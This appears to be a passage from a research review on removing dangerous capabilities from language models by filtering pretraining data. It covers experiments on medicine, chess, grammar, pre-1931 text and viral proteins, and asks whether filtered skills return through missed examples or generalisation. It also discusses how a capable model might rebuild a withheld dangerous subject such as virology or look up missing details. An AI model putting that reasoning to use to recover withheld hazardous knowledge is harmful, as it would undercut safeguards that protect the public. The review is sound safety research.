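*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) offers a plausible reason for the difference in exponents. A small model improves in any domain mostly by learning grammar, common words and other general features of language, which it can learn just as well from a filtered corpus. A larger model has already learned most of these, so more of its further improvement depends on domain-specific material, which the filtered corpus lacks.

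Roland and colleagues tested filtering on models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Their corpus contained web text, code and scientific papers, plus 1% specialist material on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. To train the filtered models for this series, they removed the specialist material on every domain except virology. For each filtered model, they calculated what fraction of its training an unfiltered model of the same size needed to match its loss. This fraction fell as the models grew in the removed domains, but stayed about the same for virology and general text.

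This supports the trend that Rathi and Radford found, using different domains and models almost three times as large. It does not test the figure of 7,000, because Roland and colleagues estimated compute from the training curve of a single unfiltered model instead of comparing finished models of many sizes. They also measured only loss, and trained only one model of each kind at 2 and 5 billion parameters, where the trend matters most.

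Roland and colleagues' other experiments gave much smaller effects. In one, they trained a 26-million-parameter model on synthetic children's stories after removing those about deadlines and time limits. The fraction was 0.65, a slowdown of only about 1.5 times. Stories about deadlines presumably share nearly all their language with other stories, so removing them had little effect. In another experiment, with an 800-million-parameter model, they labelled only half of the data, so the filter let about half of the specialist text through. The fraction was 0.85, a slowdown of less than 1.2 times.

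Glarou and Jaggi also repeated the removal of medicine in models with 113 million to about a billion parameters. They measured the loss on the wording of the correct answer to each exam question because, they note, small models' accuracy can stay near chance while their loss changes. The table shows how much higher this loss was in the filtered models than in unfiltered models of the same size.

| Parameters | Medicine, document filter | Medicine, token filter | Biology, document filter | Biology, token filter |
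|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 1.39 | 2.39 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| 224 million | 1.24 | 2.47 | 0.30 | 0.61 |
| 521 million | 1.37 | 2.61 | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| 1,030 million | 1.27 | 3.04 | 0.44 | 1.01 |

The gap in medicine grew with model size for token filtering but stayed about the same for document filtering. Part of the increase for token filtering at the largest size comes from a heavier filter, which removed 20% of tokens instead of the 15% removed at other sizes. The steady gap for document filtering is consistent with the rising slowdown that Rathi and Radford reported, because each further reduction in loss takes more compute as an unfiltered model improves, so the same gap in loss represents more compute. However, the steady gap weakens the claim that document filtering becomes more effective with size, since someone asking the larger model medical questions might not notice any greater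 effect.

The biology columns qualify Rathi and Radford's finding that filtering does little harm to neighbouring subjects. By Glarou and Jaggi's more sensitive measure, both filters raised the loss on biology questions. At the largest model size, this increase was about a third of the increase on medical questions. The loss on questions from the other subjects rose by at most 0.16. Glarou and Jaggi trained one model for each setting, so small differences between rows may be due to chance.

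The models in these experiments are all much smaller than the leading commercial models. The trend up to 5 billion parameters suggests that removing a domain would put a model of commercial size further behind an unfiltered model of the same size than it put the small ones. But the trend doesn't show that the large filtered model would perform poorly in absolute terms. A model of 1.8 billion parameters that scores at chance on a medical exam may have learned some medicine from the retained text and still be unable to use it, and a much larger model trained on the same text might answer correctly.

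The trend could also reverse. Rathi and Radford suggest that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip through a filter, or from a handful that a user supplies in the prompt. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes it as an open question whether larger models need more thorough filtering, since they learn more from each example. Answering it would require matched pairs of much larger models, one trained with the domain and one without, and few organisations could afford to train the second.

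### Training a filtered model to refuse

A model that answers medical questions with fluent nonsense can mislead people, so a developer would want it to refuse those questions. Filtering might make this harder, since the model would have to recognise a subject it has barely seen. Rathi and Radford tested this by fine-tuning their 1.8-billion-parameter chat models to give a one-sentence refusal to questions from HealthSearchQA and normal replies to everyday instructions. They ran the training with three random seeds and tested the models on new questions of both kinds.

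The model trained with token removal refused new medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, but did not refuse ordinary requests notably more often. The model trained with loss masking refused medical questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones, perhaps because its training text still contained scattered medical phrases and it learned a less clear boundary between medicine and other subjects.

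A filtered model evidently still represents the difference between medicine and other subjects. Rathi and Radford trained a linear classifier on each model's internal states to distinguish medical tokens from others. It did only marginally worse with filtered models than with the unfiltered one, and the difference shrank as the models grew. They suggest that the filtered models separate words that were in their training data from words that were not. This would also explain why earlier researchers found that removing toxic text makes a model worse at recognising toxicity. Toxic passages consist mostly of words that also appear in harmless text, so the model can't recognise them by their unfamiliar vocabulary.

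If a filtered model recognizes the removed domain by its unfamiliarity, it should have trouble telling one unfamiliar subject from another. Rathi and Radford tested this with 61-million-parameter models and papers on neurology and infectious disease. Models trained with token filtering could tell either subject from non-medical text about as well as the unfiltered model, but were substantially worse at telling the two subjects apart. A developer could therefore train such a model to refuse everything in the removed domain, but would find it harder to train it to refuse questions about infections while referring questions about the brain to a doctor.

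## How much of a withheld skill does the remaining data teach?

A filtered model's remaining ability may come from documents the filter missed or from related material the developer meant to keep. These sources are hard to tell apart in medicine and biology, because nobody can find every relevant sentence in a web corpus. But a simple program can find every check in a chess game, so Marosi and Antal could train models on none of a skill's examples, or on any fraction they chose, and measure how much of the skill the models learned anyway. Their work is a preprint, and most of its models are small.

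### Target thinning

*Target thinning* applies loss masking to part of a skill's examples. Marosi and Antal write a rule that identifies the skill's *targets*, the tokens a model learns the skill by predicting. They keep a fraction f of these targets in the training loss and mask the rest. The model is *fully supervised* at f = 1 and *never supervised* at f = 0, though even then it reads every example. *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (2025) had already proposed the f = 0 version as a safety method that lets a model respond to risky text without training it to write such text.

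The experiments cover five kinds of data:

- *Chess.* The model reads a game as a list of moves and predicts the next one. The thinned targets are replies to check.
- *Othello.* In this board game a player who has no legal move must pass. Forced passes make up 0.73% of the tokens.
- *Molecules.* SMILES is a notation that writes a molecule as a string of characters. The main thinned targets are the digits that close a ring of atoms, 5.2% of the tokens.
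- *Bracket languages.* In these artificial texts, which mathematicians call Dyck languages, the model must close four kinds of nested brackets in the right order.
- *Web text.* The skills include closing brackets, choosing between "is" and "are", continuing a count, and naming the capital of a country.

The chess models are never shown a board, but a model can learn to infer the position from the moves. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) describes a model trained on 16 million games and given no other information about chess. It predicted a legal move 99.8% of the time, and a linear classifier could read the position of the pieces from its internal state.

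For positions in check, Marosi and Antal compare the probability the model gives to legal moves with the probability it gives to *unsafe* moves, which would leave the king under attack. They define the model's competence as the legal moves' share of the combined probability.

The models are compared at equal background loss, which in chess means the loss on positions outside check. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) independently supports this choice. Across more than 6,000 saved states of language models, it found that models with the same training data and the same loss do about equally well on other tests, even if their sizes or architectures differ. Changing the training data substantially shifted the relation between loss and test performance. A performance gap between two models at equal background loss therefore points to a difference in their training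 data.

In a similar check, Marosi and Antal fitted curves of competence against background loss to some of their fully supervised models. The curves predicted competence in 98 other runs with a median error of 0.031 logits.

Thinning the training data for a skill delays learning it. A chess model with 9.7 million parameters that trained on only 10% of the replies to check reached a competence of 0.70 at a background loss 0.40 nats lower than the fully supervised model did. This means it had to become much better at chess in general before it could answer checks equally well. Dropping the same number of targets at random caused no delay.

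Filtering whole games had a similar effect to thinning. When Marosi and Antal removed games with checks until 10% of the usual share of checks remained, the delay was 87% of the delay from thinning to the same share. When 3% remained, it was 78%. The main result therefore doesn't depend on leaving the replies in the text.

### How examples and corpus support combine

Take one position in which the player to move is in check. The odds of a legal reply are the probability of a legal move divided by the probability of an unsafe one. Marosi and Antal derive how these odds depend on f from three assumptions:

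1. At a given background loss, the model's internal description of the position is the same for every f.
2. The model's prediction matches how often each move followed that description in training, counting each example by its weight.
3. None of the replies to check that followed this description would be unsafe in the position at hand.

Let s be what the replies to check contribute to the legal moves. By the third assumption they contribute nothing to the unsafe ones. Let a and b be what the rest of the corpus contributes to the legal and unsafe moves. Thinning multiplies s by f and leaves a and b alone, so the odds of a legal reply are

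(f·s + a)/b

This is a straight line in f. It starts at a/b for the never-supervised model and ends at (s + a)/b for the fully supervised one, so

odds(f) = f·odds(1) + (1 − f)·odds(0)

*Corpus support*, t, is a/s. It measures what the rest of the corpus teaches about the skill in units of what the skill's own examples add. At t = 0.014, for instance, the rest of the corpus is worth as much as 1.4% of the skill's examples. Dividing the odds at f by the odds at f = 1 gives (f·s + a)/(s + a), which equals (f + t)/(1 + t). Thinning therefore changes the log odds by

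ln((f + t)/(1 + t))

When f = 0, the never-supervised model's odds divided by the fully supervised model's odds equal t/(1 + t), so t can be measured from these two models without a thinned one.

Suppose the fully supervised model gives legal moves a probability of 0.95 in some position and unsafe moves 0.05, so its odds are 19. At t = 0.15, which is typical early in training, the never-supervised model's odds are 19 × 0.15/1.15, or about 2.5, for a probability of 0.71. At t = 0.014, a value from late in training, its odds are 19 × 0.014/1.014, or about 0.26, for a probability of 0.21. The table also includes three values of t between these two.

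| Fraction of examples kept | Probability of a legal move, t = 0.15 | Probability of a legal move, t = 0.014 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 0.3 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| 0.03 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| 0 | 0.71 | 0.21 |

Training on 3% of the examples instead of none makes a large difference when support is low, but little difference when support is high.

The competence measure pools thousands of positions, and at many of them the model is already nearly certain. A shift in log odds barely changes a probability close to 1, so a small shift at every position moves the pooled log odds by only about 0.55 to 0.67 times that amount. To account for this when testing the relation, Marosi and Antal shifted the log odds at each position separately and then pooled the results.

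The predictions were accurate in chess. The typical error was 0.039 logits for 15 thinned models with 9.7 million parameters and 0.089 logits for four models with 64 million parameters, one of which trained on only 1% of the replies to check. A formula that leaves out corpus support and changes the log odds by ln f alone was off by 0.92 and 1.59 logits, respectively. The relation also worked for capitals in web-text models with 7 billion parameters, where its error was 0.14 logits, compared with 0.61 for ln f alone. However, that test covered only one fraction (30%) and two random starts.

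The derivation concerns single positions, but one result counts against taking it literally. When Marosi and Antal replaced the single value of t for all positions with each position's own never-supervised odds, the errors in chess rose to 0.20 and 0.32 logits. Noise in individual positions may be the cause, but for now the relation describes the average over positions better than it describes any one of them.

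### Why the gap widens

In chess, corpus support fell from about 0.15 at a background loss of 2.8 nats to about 0.014 at 1.85 nats. It showed no trend with model size. Over this range, the never-supervised models' pooled odds of a legal reply to check grew 1.5-fold while the fully supervised models' odds grew fivefold, so the drop does not mean that the never-supervised models forgot how to answer a check. Early in training, both kinds of model presumably rely on general knowledge of how the pieces move. Later, the fully supervised models learn from the replies to check to rule out nearly all unsafe moves, which the other positions teach much less well.

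The shortfall therefore grows as models improve, and it grows most for models trained on no examples. Between 2.6 and 1.8 nats, it increased by 0.22 logits for models trained on 30% of the replies and by 1.39 logits for models trained on none. The formula explains this difference: as t approaches zero, the change in log odds at each position approaches ln f, which is −1.2 at f = 0.3 but has no lower limit at f = 0.

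Marosi and Antal use this to explain why Rathi and Radford's medical filters set larger models back more than smaller ones. Larger models usually reach a lower background loss, where corpus support is smaller. The explanation fits, but Marosi and Antal did not measure corpus support for medicine, and support fell at different rates for different skills.

### Where the relation fails

The relation was much less accurate for skills other than chess and the capitals. The next table gives its typical error, in logits, for six other skills in models with 9.7 million parameters. The last column gives the error of a looser version that fits two numbers to the thinned models at each level of background loss: the corpus support and how strongly competence responds to it.

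| Skill | Nothing fitted | Two numbers fitted |
|---|---|---|
| Molecules: closing a ring | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| Molecules: closing a branch | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| Othello: forced pass | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Othello: forced move | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| Bracket language: closing a bracket | 1.71 | 0.39 |
| Web text: subject–verb agreement | 0.26 | 0.10 |

An error of 0.80 logits is the difference between 50% and 69%, and 1.71 is the difference between 50% and 85%. In the bracket language, thinned models did far worse than the relation predicted, so their remaining examples helped them less than a straight line implies. This is possibly because the first assumption fails there, since a model with few bracket targets may not develop the same internal description of the text as a model with many.

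The looser version has two free parameters, so it must fit better, and it describes the data more than it tests the theory. But in all these skills, corpus support falls as the model improves.

### From small models to large ones

The delay hardly depends on model size. Marosi and Antal compared chess models at three levels of competence. In models with 9.7 million to 3 billion parameters, training on only 10% of the replies to check caused a delay of 0.29 to 0.49 nats across those levels. A tenfold increase in parameters changed the delay by at most 0.03 nats.

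This makes it possible to predict the effect on a large model from experiments on small ones. Marosi and Antal measured how much thinning lowers small models' competence at each background loss, then subtracted that amount from the curve of a larger, fully supervised model. When they tested this on chess models with fractions, sizes or training schedules left out of the calibration, the median errors were between 0.026 and 0.040 logits. In one of these tests, they used models of up to 431 million parameters to predict the results for models with 1.28 and 3 billion, but they had only one thinned model at each of the larger sizes.

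For web text, they used models with 60 million to 1 billion parameters to predict how far thinning would delay six skills in models with 7 billion. The predictions were off by 0.058 nats on average. For comparison, filtering astronomy, Rust and Chinese to 3% of their normal share delayed learning in those domains by 0.62, 0.97 and 0.29 nats in a model with 1 billion parameters.

The method starts from the curve of the large model trained on everything, which a developer who filters for safety may not want to train. Small models could probably supply this curve too, since competence follows background loss in much the same way at every size. Curves fitted mostly to smaller models were off by at most 0.16 logits for fully supervised models with at least 100 million parameters.

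A harder problem is that the six web-text skills, which include closing a bracket and naming a capital, are narrow, and a program can recognise each by a rule. Predicting virology ability would require a similarly reliable way to count examples in the small models' data, and a harmless test on which those models score above chance.

### Chess without checks

Marosi and Antal trained models of four sizes, from 9.7 million to 163 million parameters, only on games in which no check occurs. They then gave these models held-out games up to the first check, so the models were processing a check for the first time.

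In games where the player had more than one legal reply, the models ranked the player's move highest among the legal replies 65% to 68% of the time. Fully supervised models did so 68% to 71% of the time. Picking at random would match the player's move 29% of the time, and always picking the most common move would match it 41% of the time.

This near-equality is less impressive than it sounds, because the test removes illegal moves before comparing the rest. A model can do well if it has learned which moves are usually good, even if it hasn't learned that a player must get out of check. When illegal moves were included, the models trained without checks assigned only 45% to 52% of their probability to legal replies, compared with 85% to 91% for fully supervised models. Never-supervised models, whose training games included checks, did no better. The last saved version of one never-supervised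 model, with 64 million parameters, assigned 48% of its probability to moves that would have been legal if the king had not been in check, compared with 2% for the fully supervised model.

Marosi and Antal tested whether the models could tell which moves deal with a check by finding pairs of positions in which two moves swap roles. Move A ends the check and move B leaves the king under attack on one board, and the reverse is true on the other. A model that ignores the board prefers the same move both times and fails every pair, while random guessing would pass a quarter of them. The smallest model trained without checks preferred the legal move on both boards in 65% of pairs, and the largest did so in 78%. Fully supervised models managed 93% to 97%. Many pairs share a game, and using only one pair per game lowers the range for the models trained without checks to 57% to 72%. Marosi and Antal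 also had only one model of each kind and size, but the results are far above what a fixed preference for common moves could produce.

These models had learned a good part of how to escape from check without seeing any examples. They could often tell which moves would get them out of check, but they had not learned that they had to play one of them.

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, found a similar gap between following the rules and playing well. Their model has 270 million parameters, receives the board position as input, and trains on the best move according to Stockfish, a strong chess program. They removed positions that arise only when a pawn reaches the far side and becomes another piece, such as boards with three white queens. These positions made up 0.43% of the data. On such boards the model still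 chose a legal move at least 97% of the time, compared with 100% on ordinary boards, but it matched Stockfish's first choice only about 30% of the time, compared with 56%. The boards come from late in the game, so some of the drop may be due to the kind of position rather than its removal from training.

### Why the model cannot close a ring

Molecules gave the opposite result. SMILES notation marks a ring by writing the same digit after the two atoms that join, so cyclohexane, a ring of six carbon atoms, is C1CCCCC1. The first 1 opens the ring and the second closes it. Marosi and Antal trained a 9.7-million-parameter model without using the closing digits as targets. Where a ring should close, the model gave the correct digit a probability of 0.0004 and nearly always added another atom or started a branch instead.

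Several replies to a check may be legal, whereas only one digit closes a given ring, but this small difference between the tests can't explain a thousandfold difference in probability. The model may still have known something about rings, because the low probability rose to 0.36 within two training steps once the targets returned.

The more likely explanation is what the remaining targets teach. An answer to a check is an ordinary chess move, such as a capture or a king move, and the model is trained on such moves in every game. It also learns about the king's safety from positions outside check. For example, it can learn not to move a *pinned* piece, which stands between its king and an enemy piece, because moving it would expose the king. In the puzzles that Mészáros and colleagues built from the kinds of board they had removed, their model's only illegal moves were with pinned pieces.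 It made 4 such moves in the 342 positions that had a pinned piece, so it had mostly carried this rule over too.

Marosi and Antal dropped the targets in positions where the king was not in check but some move would expose it, and corpus support for answering checks fell by 63%. Dropping random sets of 28.7% and 15.7% of positions lowered it by only 33% and 19%, respectively. The experiment used small models and two random starts, but it shows that related positions supply a large part of the support.

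The rest of a molecule's string offers no such help with closing a ring. The model is still trained to write the digits that open rings, but those are always digits not currently in use. Closing a ring always requires a digit that is already in use, so if anything, the remaining targets teach the model to avoid the digits it would need.

Related examples may not be enough if the model is never trained to predict the words it needs. Marosi and Antal withheld "is", "are", "was", "were", "has" and "have" as targets when training 300-million-parameter models on web text. The models still trained on other English verbs, which also agree with their subjects, but they chose between the singular and plural forms of the withheld words no better than chance, at 50% to 51%.

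Even in chess, training on one kind of example can fail to help with a related kind. Marosi and Antal further trained their smallest model that had learned without checks on 3,072 replies to checks by a knight, which a player can never block. On new knight checks, the probability of a legal reply rose from 57% to 90%. In positions where blocking was the only legal reply, that probability fell from 39% to 35%, the same drop as after training on an equal number of ordinary moves. Each set of replies had only one training run.

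## Does the remaining ability come from missed examples or from generalisation?

A filtered model may keep some ability in the removed domain because the filter missed some examples, or because of generalisation, when something the model learned from the retained domains also applies in the removed one. A better filter would help with missed examples. But even a perfect filter would not remove ability that comes from generalisation, so a developer who wanted to remove it would also have to delete useful neighbouring material.

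The clearest test is to remove the missed examples too, retrain the model and measure again. Marosi and Antal could do this in chess, where their models learned much of how to escape from check without any examples. A search of ordinary text never finds every example, so researchers also delete related material that could have taught the skill and see whether the ability shrinks.

### French in English text

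Rathi and Radford connect GPT-2's basic French to short passages inside English web pages, such as a remark introduced with "like they say in French". Similarly, *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models* (2022) attributes some of English models' ability in other languages to foreign text in their training data.

Missed examples are the natural explanation for any French vocabulary that remains, even without a second training run to test this. Vocabulary is mostly arbitrary, so a model could not infer from English alone that *chien* means "dog". If it can translate the word, the word must have appeared in its training data or in the prompt. Grammar is less clear, because French word order resembles that of English and a model could generalise some of it from English.

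Testing a model on arbitrary information from the removed domain can therefore reveal that some examples were left in the training data. A correct answer about a grammar rule doesn't show this, because the model might have worked out the rule from similar ones.

### A rare phrase and its relatives

English speakers sometimes say "a beautiful five days". The phrase is odd because "a" normally goes with a singular noun and numbers normally come before adjectives. In *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, Misra and Mahowald (2024) found 2,448 phrases of this form in a corpus of 100 million tokens, in about 0.02% of the utterances. They trained one set of small models on the full corpus and another on a version without these phrases, with other text added to keep the length the same.

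The test has 2,027 phrases that do not occur in the corpus. To pass an item, a model must score the correct phrase above four faulty versions, such as "a five beautiful days" and "beautiful five days". Random guessing would pass 6.25% of items. Models trained on the full corpus passed 70%, and those trained without the construction passed 47%, so most of the ability remained after the examples were removed.

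Examples that the search missed might explain that 47%. The search found 17 of the 18 examples in the last sample that Misra and Mahowald checked by hand. They assumed that it had missed at most 300 in the whole corpus, but a sample of 18 is too small to rule out 600. To test how much models could learn from 300 examples, they replaced 300 of the genuine phrases with phrases in an impossible word order, like "five beautiful a days", and the models' scores hardly changed.

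In a more drastic and more convincing version of this experiment, Misra and Mahowald replaced all 2,448 phrases with the impossible order and tested the models on that order in the same way. The models passed 37% of the tests, compared with 47% for models tested on the genuine construction after training without any known examples of it. A few hundred missed examples are therefore unlikely to account for the 47% by themselves. Models must also learn from other parts of English, which help more with the genuine construction than with the impossible order.

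Misra and Mahowald then looked for the source of this help by also removing constructions that might be related:

- Phrases like "a few days", in which "a" also precedes a plural noun, occur about 55,000 times. Together with sentences that treat an amount as a single thing, such as "6 months is a long time", they come to about 63,000.
- Adjectives follow "a" or "an" about 14.6 times as often as numbers do. Evening out the two frequencies meant removing about 572,000 utterances.
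- Phrases like "the usual forty dollars fine", with "the" or a similar word in place of "a", occur about 16,000 times.

Models that had never seen the construction gave it a substantially lower score when they also lacked the material in the first or second item. Removing related phrases, such as those that treat an amount as a single thing, made the construction 36.5% less likely on average. Removing an equally large random part of the corpus did much less harm, so the drop can't be explained by the loss of text alone. Removing phrases like "the usual forty dollars fine" made almost no difference, although they look the most similar to the construction. A developer trying to remove the related examples that teach a skill could therefore easily remove the wrong ones.

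Related constructions mattered much less to models that had trained on the construction itself. This fits Marosi and Antal's formula, in which support from the rest of the corpus adds to what a model learns from the skill's own examples. Support that is small compared with a full set of examples may be nearly all that a filtered model has.

### Which sentences teach a rule

Misra and Mahowald had to guess which constructions might be related. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used a calculation to choose the sentences instead. They built on a 2024 study by Patil and colleagues, who deleted the sentences that directly show a grammatical rule, one rule at a time, and found that models could still learn the rule, with a modest average drop in performance. That study showed that other sentences help, but didn't identify which ones.

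Dai and colleagues used *influence functions*, which estimate how a trained model's behaviour would change if one training sentence counted slightly more or less. For each sentence they calculated the gradient g of its loss, which describes how the loss responds to small changes in the model's parameters. They calculated another gradient, q, for the model's loss on a grammar test. The influence score is

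qᵀBg / √(gᵀBg)

where B is a correction for how sharply the training loss curves in different directions. The score is high when training on the sentence moves the parameters in a direction that also improves the test result. The denominator prevents sentences with unusually large gradients from dominating the ranking.

They applied this to 15 grammatical rules in 67-million-parameter models trained on Wikipedia. For each rule, they set aside the sentences that a hand-written filter recognised as direct examples. They then removed the 60,000 most influential of the remaining sentences, about 2.5% of the corpus, and retrained the model. For comparison, they removed 60,000 random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency.

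Removing the influential sentences reduced accuracy more than removing random ones for every rule in all five sets of models. The extra drop ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. The median is the better guide because some of the largest drops were for rules that even the full models had barely learned. The influential sentences also tended to share grammatical structure with the rule, meeting the filter's structural conditions at a median of 4.7 times the rate of the random ones.

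These results support generalisation as the explanation, but they do not rule out missed examples. Dai and colleagues did not check by hand how many direct examples their filters had missed. Direct examples tend to be influential, so any missed ones would probably have ended up among the 60,000. Dai and colleagues expect few, because the filters, which come from Patil and colleagues, were designed to delete too much rather than too little.

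Some of their "indirect" sentences would count as direct under a wider definition. One test checks whether a model rates "this sketch" as more likely than "this sketches". The filter for this rule removes only phrases with nouns from the test's list, so "those products" stays in the corpus and counts as indirect evidence. Someone who wanted to remove every example of "this" and "those" agreeing with nouns would call the same phrase a missed example. Whether the remaining ability comes from missed examples or from generalisation therefore depends on how a developer defines the removed domain. For example, a paper on a harmless relative of a dangerous virus could count as either a missed example or indirect evidence.

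### Generalisation that is hardly there

A model that scores above chance after filtering need not have generalised the rule in question. Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, tested rules that children learn although they hear very few examples that would settle them. They trained models on 10 to 50 million words of the kind of language children meet, with and without the decisive examples of two rules:

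- *Question formation.* To turn "The man who can swim will leave" into a question, a speaker moves "will" to the front, although "can" comes first in the sentence. Decisive examples made up about 0.2% of the sentences.
- *Binding.* In "The boy said the girl likes herself", the last word must refer to the girl, so "himself" would be wrong. Decisive examples made up about 0.07%.

The table gives the percentage of sentence pairs in which a model preferred the correct sentence. Chance is 50%. The transformers are small models related to current language models. The 5-gram model only counts sequences of up to five words, so it cannot represent a rule about clauses.

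| Rule and training size | Transformer, examples removed | Transformer, examples kept | 5-gram model, examples removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, 10 million words | 55.7 | 55.0 | 60.7 |
| Questions, 30 million | 54.7 | 53.3 | 56.8 |
| Questions, 50 million | 53.8 | 54.1 | 56.9 |
| Binding, 10 million | 52.8 | 53.4 | 45.3 |
| Binding, 30 million | 57.6 | 57.3 | 43.1 |
| Binding, 50 million | 65.1 | 62.1 | 43.1 |

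Removing the examples had no consistent effect on the transformers. For questions, this is weak evidence of generalisation, because the transformers scored close to chance even with the examples, and the 5-gram model did slightly better by counting words. The binding results are stronger evidence. With 50 million words of training data, the transformers scored well above both chance and the 5-gram model, whether or not they had trained on the decisive examples. The three-point difference between transformers trained with and without those examples is about the same as the variation between training runs.

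### Facts pieced together from hints

A model may be able to recover a fact that no training document states. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) gave five well-known cities meaningless names such as "City 50337". They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, on about 5,000 statements per city about its location, typically a distance such as that from City 50337 to Sydney. They used only distances to cities at least 2,000 km away and added noise to them.

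The fine-tuned models estimated distances to other faraway cities with an average error of 283 km. They had evidently inferred that City 50337 was Paris, because they also answered questions of a kind absent from the fine-tuning data, such as which country the city is in or what people eat there. They did this without written reasoning and without any of the distances in the prompt. Across ten fine-tuned models, the correct answers were consistently more likely than when Treutlein and colleagues asked the same questions with the wrong city names.

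The other tasks had a similar design. Models fine-tuned only on inputs and outputs of an unnamed function could often give its definition, and models fine-tuned on single coin flips could identify whether the coin was biased. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) groups these results with a later finding by Betley and colleagues that models fine-tuned to behave in a certain way can describe that behaviour. But Treutlein and colleagues' models failed to learn some functions and were generally unreliable. GPT-4, the stronger model, did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks given to both.

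Treutlein and colleagues wrote the fine-tuning data for these experiments themselves, so it contained no missed examples. However, the models had less to infer than a filtered model would. GPT-3.5 had already learned about Paris, including its location and food, during pretraining, and only had to connect a new name to this information. A model trained without any text about Paris could have located City 50337 on a map but couldn't have described its restaurants.

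The hints were also unusually plentiful. Exact distances from three cities are normally enough to locate a point on the globe, and the models had thousands of consistent, if noisy, statements. Treutlein and colleagues did not look for the smallest number that would work. In a filtered corpus, hints about a withheld fact might be few, contradictory and scattered among hundreds of millions of documents. The experiment shows that models can make this kind of inference, and the comparison with GPT-4 suggests that more capable models are better at it, but neither shows how often it would happen in pretraining.

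### A model limited to text from before 1931

Limiting training data to text from before a historical date removes whole fields at once. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model, on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They filtered the corpus for anachronisms, because misdated documents and later editors' introductions can let in modern text.

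Some later text got past the filter. An earlier version of talkie with 7 billion parameters had learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, which began in 1933, and could name laws he signed. The larger version had also learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. Neither version could have deduced these facts from older text, so, like French vocabulary, they indicate that the training data included examples containing them. Levine and colleagues attribute them to imperfect filtering. Later training may have added a little, since they fine-tuned the chat version partly on conversations between talkie and Claude, a modern model.

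Programming is a better test of generalisation, because a few leaked pages would hardly teach a model to program. Levine and colleagues gave a standard set of problems in Python, a programming language from the 1990s, to models trained on the old texts and to models of the same design trained on the modern web. The prompt included several Python functions as examples, and each model had 100 attempts at each problem. The models trained on old texts solved far fewer problems. All their correct answers were either one-line programs, such as one that adds two numbers, or slightly changed versions of an example in the prompt.

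In the best example, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by shifting every letter five places along the alphabet. The model wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests that the model understands inverse functions. If so, a general idea from old books helped with a new subject, but nearly all the Python was already in the prompt. Larger models did better on the test, though progress was slow.

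Rebuilding a missing subject is probably easier for a developer's filtered model than for talkie. Talkie's corpus contains almost nothing about digital computers, whereas a developer who removes one branch of biology keeps the rest. The old texts are also poor training material because software transcribed them from scanned pages. In a controlled comparison, models trained on uncorrected software transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions, and simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Some of talkie's weakness in Python may therefore come from poorly transcribed text.

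### Rebuilding a subject from first principles

Critics of filtering worry that a model stronger than any of these might reason well enough to rebuild a removed subject from general principles. A user could describe the effect they want without naming the subject, and the model could work towards it from ordinary physics and chemistry. News reports, novels and textbooks would help, because they often mention what a field has achieved even when they leave out the methods. A developer could prevent this only by removing the general knowledge or the problem-solving ability that makes the model useful.

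The main reply is that much of a practical subject can't be deduced. A model trained without medicine might work out from biology that a drug which widens blood vessels will lower blood pressure, but not the usual dose, which doctors know from trials on patients. Laboratory work depends on many details like this, including which step tends to fail and what a good result looks like. Even people who understand the principles well have to run experiments to learn these details.

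This reply is convincing for a model that works alone from memory, but weaker for one that can search the web or whose user runs experiments and reports the results. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could already answer simple biology questions from an abstract in the prompt. A stronger model might work out from general principles which details it lacks and then look them up. Filtering would still slow the user down and introduce mistakes, but it would no longer prevent the user from getting the knowledge.

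The disagreement is therefore partly about what an ability consists of. The evidence for generalisation is strongest for rules, such as those of grammar and chess, and even there generalisation depends on the corpus containing the right kinds of related examples. The experiments on facts cover cases in which many hints point to a single answer that the model can already describe. They are not evidence that a model could recover an isolated measurement that appears nowhere in its training data.

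There is hardly any evidence about procedures, meaning long sequences of steps that must work in practice. The nearest case is Talkie's Python, but its programs were only a line or two of new code. Unlike the leading models of 2026, none of the models in these experiments reasoned at length before answering, so their failures provide little evidence about what a strong reasoner could rebuild. Researchers could test this safely by removing a harmless craft, such as bread-making, from a capable model's training data. They could let the model reason without a length limit, have people follow its instructions, and compare the bread with what they bake from an unfiltered model's recipe.

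## Do models of images, proteins and genomes behave in the same way?

Protein databases record which organism each sequence comes from, so a developer can remove a domain of proteins more cleanly than a domain of text. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) used these records to train models without viral proteins. Protein models help researchers develop medicines, but a model that predicts how mutations affect viruses could also help someone make a virus more dangerous. Developers usually release these models with open weights, so they rely mainly on data filtering as a safeguard.

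### Protein models trained without viruses

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters from an alphabet of twenty. ESM-2, a widely used family of protein models, learns to predict hidden letters in the string from the letters on both sides. Assigning equal probability to all twenty letters would give a loss of about 3.0 nats.

Maiwald and colleagues trained ESM-2 models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, on about 315 billion tokens each. They compared unfiltered models with models trained on data from one of four filters, each of which removed everything the previous one did and more:

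1. proteins from viruses that infect humans, which make up 0.11% of the database;
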